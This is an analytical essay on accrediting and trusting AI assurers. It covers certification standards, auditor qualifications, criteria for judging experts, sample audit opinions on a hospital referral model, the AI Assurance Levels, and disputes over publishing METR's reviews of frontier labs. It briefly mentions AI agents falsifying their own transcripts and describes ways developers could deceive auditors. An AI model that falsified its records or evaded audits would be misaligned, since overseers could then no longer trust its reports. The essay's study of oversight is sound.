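Bodies that certify AI management systems already face more formal oversight than other AI assurers. To be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, they must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team must know and how much time the audit needs. The audit-time requirement limits a common form of corner-cutting, since a certifier competing on price will be tempted to send fewer people for fewer days.

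In September 2025 UKAS reported that it was carrying out witnessed assessments in the UK, the US, China and India. In these assessments, UKAS assessors watch a certifier conduct an audit. They can see whether an auditor accepts a vague answer or asks to see the logs, which an exam would not reveal. However, the auditor may be more careful than usual because they know they are being watched.

Like a certificate, accreditation has a limited scope. UKAS accreditation to certify management systems does not show that a firm can estimate the error rate of a referral model.

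### Qualifications for individuals

Several organisations already sell qualifications to people who want to assess AI. Three of the best known differ mainly in the job they prepare people for:

| Qualification | What it tests | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, from the privacy association IAPP | Knowledge of AI law, risks and governance, by multiple-choice exam | That the person can test a system |
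| Advanced in AI Audit, from the IT audit association ISACA | Knowledge of AI governance, operations and audit techniques, by multiple-choice exam, for people who already hold an audit qualification | That the person can find a fault nobody has listed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor, from various training companies | How to plan and lead an audit of a management system, usually after about a week's course | That the person can judge whether a product is safe |

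The UK government found in 2025 that the quality of existing AI assurance certifications was hard to determine, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train their auditors in-house, because relevant courses are expensive and few have much practical use. The research also concluded that auditors must be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. A multiple-choice exam is a poor way to test that ability, because it can show that candidates know a system should treat patients fairly but can't easily show whether they could judge the complaint of the two patients with long and short referral letters.

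There is no good public evidence that any of these qualifications leads to better judgements about AI. The nearest evidence comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which Groves and colleagues cite, analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that less trained and less experienced teams reported fewer violations. This suggests that training matters, but the teams weren't assigned at random, and an audit that reports more violations isn't always more accurate. Checking for blocked fire exits is also easier than predicting how clinicians will use a model.

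Researchers could check fairly cheaply whether a training course works by giving assurers a planted-fault test before and after it, and comparing their results with those of assurers still waiting to take the course. If half of the untrained assurers find the fault, the study would need a little over 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% among the trained ones. About 12,500 people work in the UK's AI assurance sector, so recruitment should be possible. Awarding bodies could run the study with their own candidates, but they would risk finding that their product doesn't work.

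### The case against credentials

AI changes faster than exam syllabuses. Somebody who qualified in early 2025 would probably have learned nothing about agents that falsify their own transcripts, which METR found at OpenAI in 2026. Standards can also keep assurers' methods out of date. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards constrain what assurers do, though others welcomed the consistency. A disciplinary panel is also less likely to punish an assurer who follows an outdated method exactly than one who tries a better method and gets it wrong.

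The usual proposal for keeping assurers' skills current is to require continuing training, as the Partnership on AI recommends. This only partly solves the problem, because hours of training measure attendance rather than skill. Groves and colleagues make a better proposal, to divide certification into modules. Sampling, independence and record-keeping change slowly, so a profession can examine assurers on them once, thoroughly, while a module on testing agents could expire after a year. Peer reviewers should also ask whether the assurer had good reasons for choosing a method, rather than whether the method was on a list.

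Credentials can also keep out people who do valuable work. Academics, helped by 155 students, showed how little New York's hiring law revealed. Few of them would have paid for an audit qualification or spent two years under a supervisor. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." A sociologist who understands housing discrimination may know better than any certified auditor which fairness test a housing system needs.

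A profession can limit this damage by controlling who signs a formal opinion and leaving everyone free to investigate and publish. Doctors have a protected title, for example, but anybody may criticise a hospital. The sociologist could also join a certified assurer's team as an expert, and funders could pay the fees of non-profit groups. A developer could still use the register as an excuse to keep a critical academic away from its model, so any law that gives registered assurers a right of access should say that researchers may have it too.

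"Registered AI assurer" could also become a marketing label that doesn't indicate good work. Under Jacovi and Miller's causal test, the title gives a good reason for trust only if bad assurers would fail to get it or would lose it. At first nobody will be able to tell, because a new register has no record. After a few years, the professional body could publish how many files its reviewers opened, how many they found deficient and how many members it removed. If it had reviewed 500 files and removed nobody, its members might be excellent, but a hospital would be right to ask what the grounds for expulsion are.

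Discipline is particularly difficult under the British plan because the code will be voluntary. A careless assurer can decline to join, and an expelled one can keep working. Buyers could change that without new legislation. If the health service paid only for opinions signed by registered assurers, an assurer who lost registration would lose most of the hospital market. The rule should apply only to the signed opinion, so that a hospital could still act on a fault found by someone unregistered, such as a student.

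## How an opinion gives others grounds for trust

Suppose a student tells the hospital that the referral system misfiles letters from locum doctors, and the registered assurer replies that it doesn't. The managers can't repeat the test themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. If they asked a third expert, they would have to decide whether to believe that one too.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a layperson who hears two experts disagree and doesn't know enough about the subject to judge who is right. He thought the layperson could still use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records.

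### What a layperson can judge

A manager may be unable to assess a claim about confidence bounds but can still notice how well each side argues. If the student lists 12 misfiled letters and the assurer answers only that they have 20 years' experience, the student has argued better. Goldman regarded this as real but limited evidence, because a quick and confident reply may only show skill at debating. Forms of AI assurance differ greatly in how much reasoning they give. METR publishes its reasons and its disagreements with Anthropic, while a management system certificate names a standard and a scope and gives hardly any reasons.

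Agreement from other experts counts only if they would have disagreed had the facts been different. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so their number adds no evidence. Suppose an assurer passes 90 of every 100 sound systems and 30 of every 100 unsound ones. If a hospital starts with even odds that a system is sound, a pass raises the probability to 75%. A second pass, from an assurer with the same record who tests the system independently, raises it to 90%. If the second assurer just reads the first one's report and endorses it, the probability stays at 75%. Second opinions of either kind are rare in AI assurance, partly because few organisations can give them.

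Credentials are currently the weakest of the five, because Britain has no working register of AI assurers and nobody has shown that the existing qualifications lead to better judgements.

Information about interests is easier to find. A reader can often learn who paid for a review. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment this autumn, although it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Affiliations matter as well as money. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed much research on catastrophic risks from AI. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, finds little trust in either the industry or the safety advocates who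 come from inside it.

These ties are relevant, but a reader has to ask which way each one might bias the evaluator. An evaluator who already believes that AI is very dangerous may be too ready to find danger, so their finding of low risk deserves more weight. But the same evaluator also wants the developer to invite them back, which gives them a reason to understate the risk. A reader who knows about both pressures can't simply add them up, but can judge the finding better than a reader who knows only that the evaluator is "independent".

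Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. A layperson can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse but can see whether it happens. Likewise, the hospital could check after a year how many letters in the routine pile were urgent. If assurers published their opinions and hospitals published the outcomes, a manager could compare assurers without understanding their methods. Nobody compiles such a record, and nobody could compile one for catastrophic risks from frontier models. METR's published reviews are useful for showing how it reasons, but they can't yet show how often it is right about risk.

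### Two opinions on the referral system

A good report can supply some of this evidence itself. Here are two invented opinions on the hospital's system. The first only asserts:

> Our team of leading experts independently assessed the referral system using a rigorous proprietary method based on international best practice. In our opinion, the system is safe, fair and trustworthy for use in healthcare.

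The second gives grounds:

> We examined version 4.2 of the referral system, with its urgency threshold at 0.50, as the hospital's adult clinics used it in November 2026. We did not examine letters about children. The hospital and the developer agreed on the criterion that the system should file as routine fewer than one in a hundred of the letters that at least two of three consultants mark urgent. We drew 1,500 letters at random from the past year's post and ran the original scans through the system. At least two consultants marked 300 of them urgent, and the system filed none of those as routine. We saw the system's answers and the developer's test logs, but not the model's internals or training data. In our opinion, which gives reasonable assurance, the system met the criterion. Another 40 letters each had an urgent mark from only one consultant, and the system filed two of these as routine.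 If the criterion had required only one urgent mark, we could not have given this opinion. The developer chose and paid us. It removed a paragraph about how the model works from this report, but our conclusion did not depend on that paragraph. This opinion lapses on 30 November 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model or the threshold, or if more than a fifth of the practices that write to the hospital start drafting their letters with AI.

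Unlike the first opinion, the second gives people details they can check or act on. A manager who knows no statistics can still use much of it. If the hospital treats children, the manager can stop reading at the second sentence. The IT department can check that the clinic runs version 4.2 with the threshold at 0.50. A patients' group that prefers the more cautious definition of "urgent" can see that the system would not have passed under it, since two errors in 340 letters are compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. The hospital could also pay a statistician for an afternoon to say whether 300 letters are enough.

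If the system became twice as bad, the first opinion could stay the same, but the second assurer would probably have to report errors. The first assurer could add 40 pages about the firm's values and methods without giving the hospital a better reason to rely on the conclusion.

The second opinion could still be false. The managers haven't seen the 1,500 letters and have to trust that the assurer tested the system on them. But a specific lie is riskier than a vague one, because three consultants know whether they marked the letters and the system's log would show whether anyone ran the letters through it.

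Some published reviews already include statements of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with the exact dates of its assessment window and states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers try to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced a conclusion. Readers can then use their own judgement where the evidence is public and rely on METR's only for the rest.

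### When an opinion expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about frontier AI can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it stops being true.

They would also check different things at different intervals. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Filters, settings and users' behaviour can change at any time, so auditors need automatic monitoring. For the hospital, this could mean reviewing the developer's procedures every year, retesting each new version, and automatically alerting the assurer whenever somebody changes the threshold.

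If every software change cancels the opinion, a developer that releases an update every three weeks will almost never have a valid one. The assurer could avoid this by agreeing in advance which changes need only a quick test, such as running the same 300 letters through the new version. That test would become easier to pass if the developer learned which letters were in it, so the assurer would have to keep the letters secret or replace some each time.

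Somebody also has to tell readers when an opinion has lapsed. The developer has little reason to announce this if the opinion was favourable, and a hospital that saved the document in January may still be relying on it in June. The assurer could remedy this simply by keeping a public page that lists each opinion as current or lapsed, with the reason. In its May review, METR made a narrower promise to publish a further update if Anthropic changed its public report in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. Readers would learn of those changes, but they also need to know when the models have changed.

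### The four AI Assurance Levels

Limited and reasonable assurance tell a reader roughly how much work stands behind an opinion, but accountants didn't design them with frontier AI companies in mind. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of these companies:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
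| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to important systems, safety cases, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
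| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company didn't disclose | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, physical inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Perhaps late 2027 |

Each level also leaves something that the auditors can't rule out. At AAL-1, they take most of what the company tells them at face value, so they would miss intentional concealment. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, a company could still deceive them by extremely sophisticated means, such as compromising the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues accept that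 a very suspicious reader would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for readers such as rival governments checking that each other's companies are keeping to an agreement, but it could still fail against a completely new method of evasion.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

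The forecast for AAL-2 now looks slightly early but not far off. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and, as Bot Mutiny reports, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The duration and access resemble those of an AAL-2 audit. But METR mainly investigated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also have checked whether the company follows its safety practices more broadly.

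AAL-3 is much further away. It calls for several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described deeper access for one evaluator, though Anthropic could still require some redactions. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that OpenMined had tested secure enclaves, a technique relevant to AAL-4, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small, non-production systems. The separate trial in August, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also used a small model.

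METR's autumn assessment also shows a weakness in the scale. Each level combines duration, access, scope and independence, but an audit may reach AAL-2 for access and only AAL-1 for scope, a difference that a single label hides. The level also describes how closely the auditors looked, not what they found, so an audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer could truthfully advertise an "AAL-2 audit" that went badly, and few customers would realise.

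### What the public takes from assurance

The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit commissioned Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) to find out how to explain AI assurance to the public. Researchers ran online focus groups with 35 people, who each attended two 90-minute sessions a week apart.

None of them had heard the term "AI assurance", but they quickly understood it by comparing it with car safety tests and school inspections. Checks on safety reassured them, but checks on fairness reassured them much less, because most didn't see how software could be biased.

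The participants rarely investigated whether a product deserved trust. They relied on the brand, whether friends used it, how professional it looked, and symbols such as the padlock in a web browser. Most said that knowing an AI product had a certificate would be enough if the certifier was independent and expert. They distrusted assurance given only by the developer. Assurance wasn't enough for products that felt risky, such as self-driving cars, and many participants wanted to see other people use them first.

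Thinks Insight & Strategy conclude that the public want shortcuts rather than details, and advise assurers to promote "the 'who' rather than the 'what'". This is probably good advice for increasing trust, although a sample of 35 people can't show how common any view is. It is incomplete as advice for justifying trust, because a certificate from a well-known body would reassure these participants whether or not anyone had examined the product carefully. Another of their shortcuts, the look of a product, is almost the same as the polished interface in Jacovi and Miller's example of unwarranted trust.

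The participants' demand for an independent and expert certifier fits Goldman's list well, since it concerns interests and credentials. People with jobs and families don't have time to read an audit report for every app. It can be reasonable for them to rely on a certificate without reading the report, as long as somebody else reads it and would object publicly if it were poor. The details in an opinion therefore help patients who never see them, because journalists, rival assurers and hospital statisticians read them.

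The padlock is an example of a shortcut that can mislead. It means only that the connection to a website is encrypted, and a fraudster's website can have one too, but participants took it as a sign that someone had checked the website and found it safe.

### The expectation gap

Financial auditors have faced an "expectation gap" for decades, a difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors do. Many people believe, for example, that a clean audit opinion means the company is well run, will survive the year and is free of fraud. The auditor has concluded only, with reasonable assurance, that the accounts contain no material misstatement.

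In a New Zealand study published in 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter examined the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what it sees them do. Roughly a third of the gap came from unreasonable expectations, such as wanting auditors to guarantee that the accounts are perfect. About half came from duties the public could reasonably expect but the standards didn't require. About a sixth came from auditors failing to do what the standards already required.

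This division is useful because each part needs a different remedy. Better explanations can correct unreasonable expectations, but they can't fix weak standards or careless auditing. A profession that responds to every complaint by offering to educate the public assumes that the public is always at fault.

A patient who learns that the hospital's system has "passed an independent audit" may assume that it never misses a cancer, which no test could establish. The patient may also assume that the assurer looked at children's letters. That expectation is reasonable, and the remedy is to test the system on more of these letters. If the assurer promised to test the system on the original scans but used clean typed copies, somebody should discipline the assurer.

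The gap could be particularly wide for frontier AI because many people will assume that an auditor would catch a company that was lying. Brundage and colleagues state that audits at the two lower levels are less likely to detect deliberate deception than honest mistakes, and those are the only levels that look feasible today. Auditors working at these levels should state on the first page of their report that they assumed the company was not deceiving them.

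### Audits as a source of comfort

A worse possibility is that audits reassure people without telling them much. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued this in *The Audit Society* (1997), after Britain had spent years extending audit from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

Power argues that because auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, they examine its internal system of checks instead, which gives the organisation a reason to produce records that auditors can follow. Staff may then put their effort into whatever leaves a record, or a separate office may produce the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before. In both cases, auditors find an orderly system and outsiders feel reassured, but neither group learns much about the work itself. Power also noticed that failures rarely reduce people's trust in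 auditing in general. Since nobody can easily observe what an audit has prevented, people blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits.

Much in AI assurance fits this description. A developer can keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while accepting a high error rate. Three organisations took comfort from the Nimrod's safety case while the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft remained unresolved in the file.

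Critics replied that Power used the word "audit" for too many things, including inspections and performance targets, so that evidence against one seemed to count against all. The criticism has some merit, because a certifier reading procedures and a team rerunning 300 letters could both call their work an audit, but Power's argument applies much better to the certifier.

The Gujarat experiment is a better reply. Auditors there produced comfort almost exactly as Power describes until the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. Their reports then became far more accurate. So audits can produce knowledge under the right conditions, even where they had been producing very little.

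Defenders of audit also argue that without outside assurers, the public would have only the developer's word. But a poor audit can be worse than none if it replaces some other precaution. Without an opinion, the hospital might have had a clinician reread the whole routine pile for two months. If the managers cancel that check because an assurer who barely looked has passed the system, patients are in more danger than if there had been no audit. Power didn't propose abolishing audits, but this risk is a good reason to keep direct checks alongside them.

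One sign that an audit is more than a ritual is that the assurer sometimes reaches a conclusion the client dislikes. In May, for example, METR found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, a finding that a ritual would not have produced. Another sign is that outsiders learn more from the published report than the verdict, though this depends on what the developer lets the assurer publish.

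### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the companies' negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

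*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

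A developer's power to block reports can mislead readers even if the developer removes no details from the reports it approves. Suppose that evaluators write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and that the developer blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, six favourable, and the evaluators can truthfully state in each that the developer removed nothing. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and that its feedback had not changed their conclusions. This is reassuring about their review, but readers can't tell from it whether a veto has ever stopped another one. Evaluators could partly solve this by announcing each engagement when it begins, so that readers could notice a missing report.

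Developers have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious users and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. But a person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information a reader needs to judge the risk.

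Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims about losing control of AI, because the companies' claims are too vague and the science is too young. If evaluators published their evidence, outsiders would still have to trust that they aren't lying, but not that they judged every hard question correctly. Publication would also let companies learn from one another's safety work, bring in scientists who don't profit from faster progress, and let others evaluate the evaluators, making it harder for a developer to hide that it had hired a friendly one.

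The proposal would improve three kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. Readers could examine the arguments, other experts could agree or disagree for their own reasons, and evaluators would build a track record. Detailed reports would also let rivals copy safety methods, which is a benefit, but developers fear that the same detail may let rivals copy something that makes their models more capable. For people who think AI is already advancing too fast, this is a safety objection as well as a commercial one.

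The autumn assessment of Anthropic tested both arguments. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic let METR state this conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

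*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what outside readers can miss. Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it gave readers a different impression from the private version, and METR could correct this only because it had seen both.

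Experts can publish more than a verdict without publishing all their evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which researchers who disclose less must also claim less. Researchers would normally publish everything that others need to repeat the work. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary, and readers could treat the claim as strong but qualified. If even confidential review is impossible, they could still mention the claim, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

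By that standard, METR's access amounts to a confidential review of Anthropic's claims. METR's own judgements about the redacted evidence have had no such review, because outsiders can't see that evidence. On 27 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

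Anthropic could reasonably refuse to send trade secrets to a parliamentary committee, which might not be able to keep them confidential. It would be harder to justify refusing to let a second evaluator, or a government institute that already handles secret material, spend a few days examining the same evidence in a locked room. The second reviewer could then tell the committee whether the redacted material supports METR's conclusion, without revealing any of it. The MPs would still be taking an expert's word, but they could compare two experts' opinions, and the second expert would have been free to disagree after seeing the same evidence.
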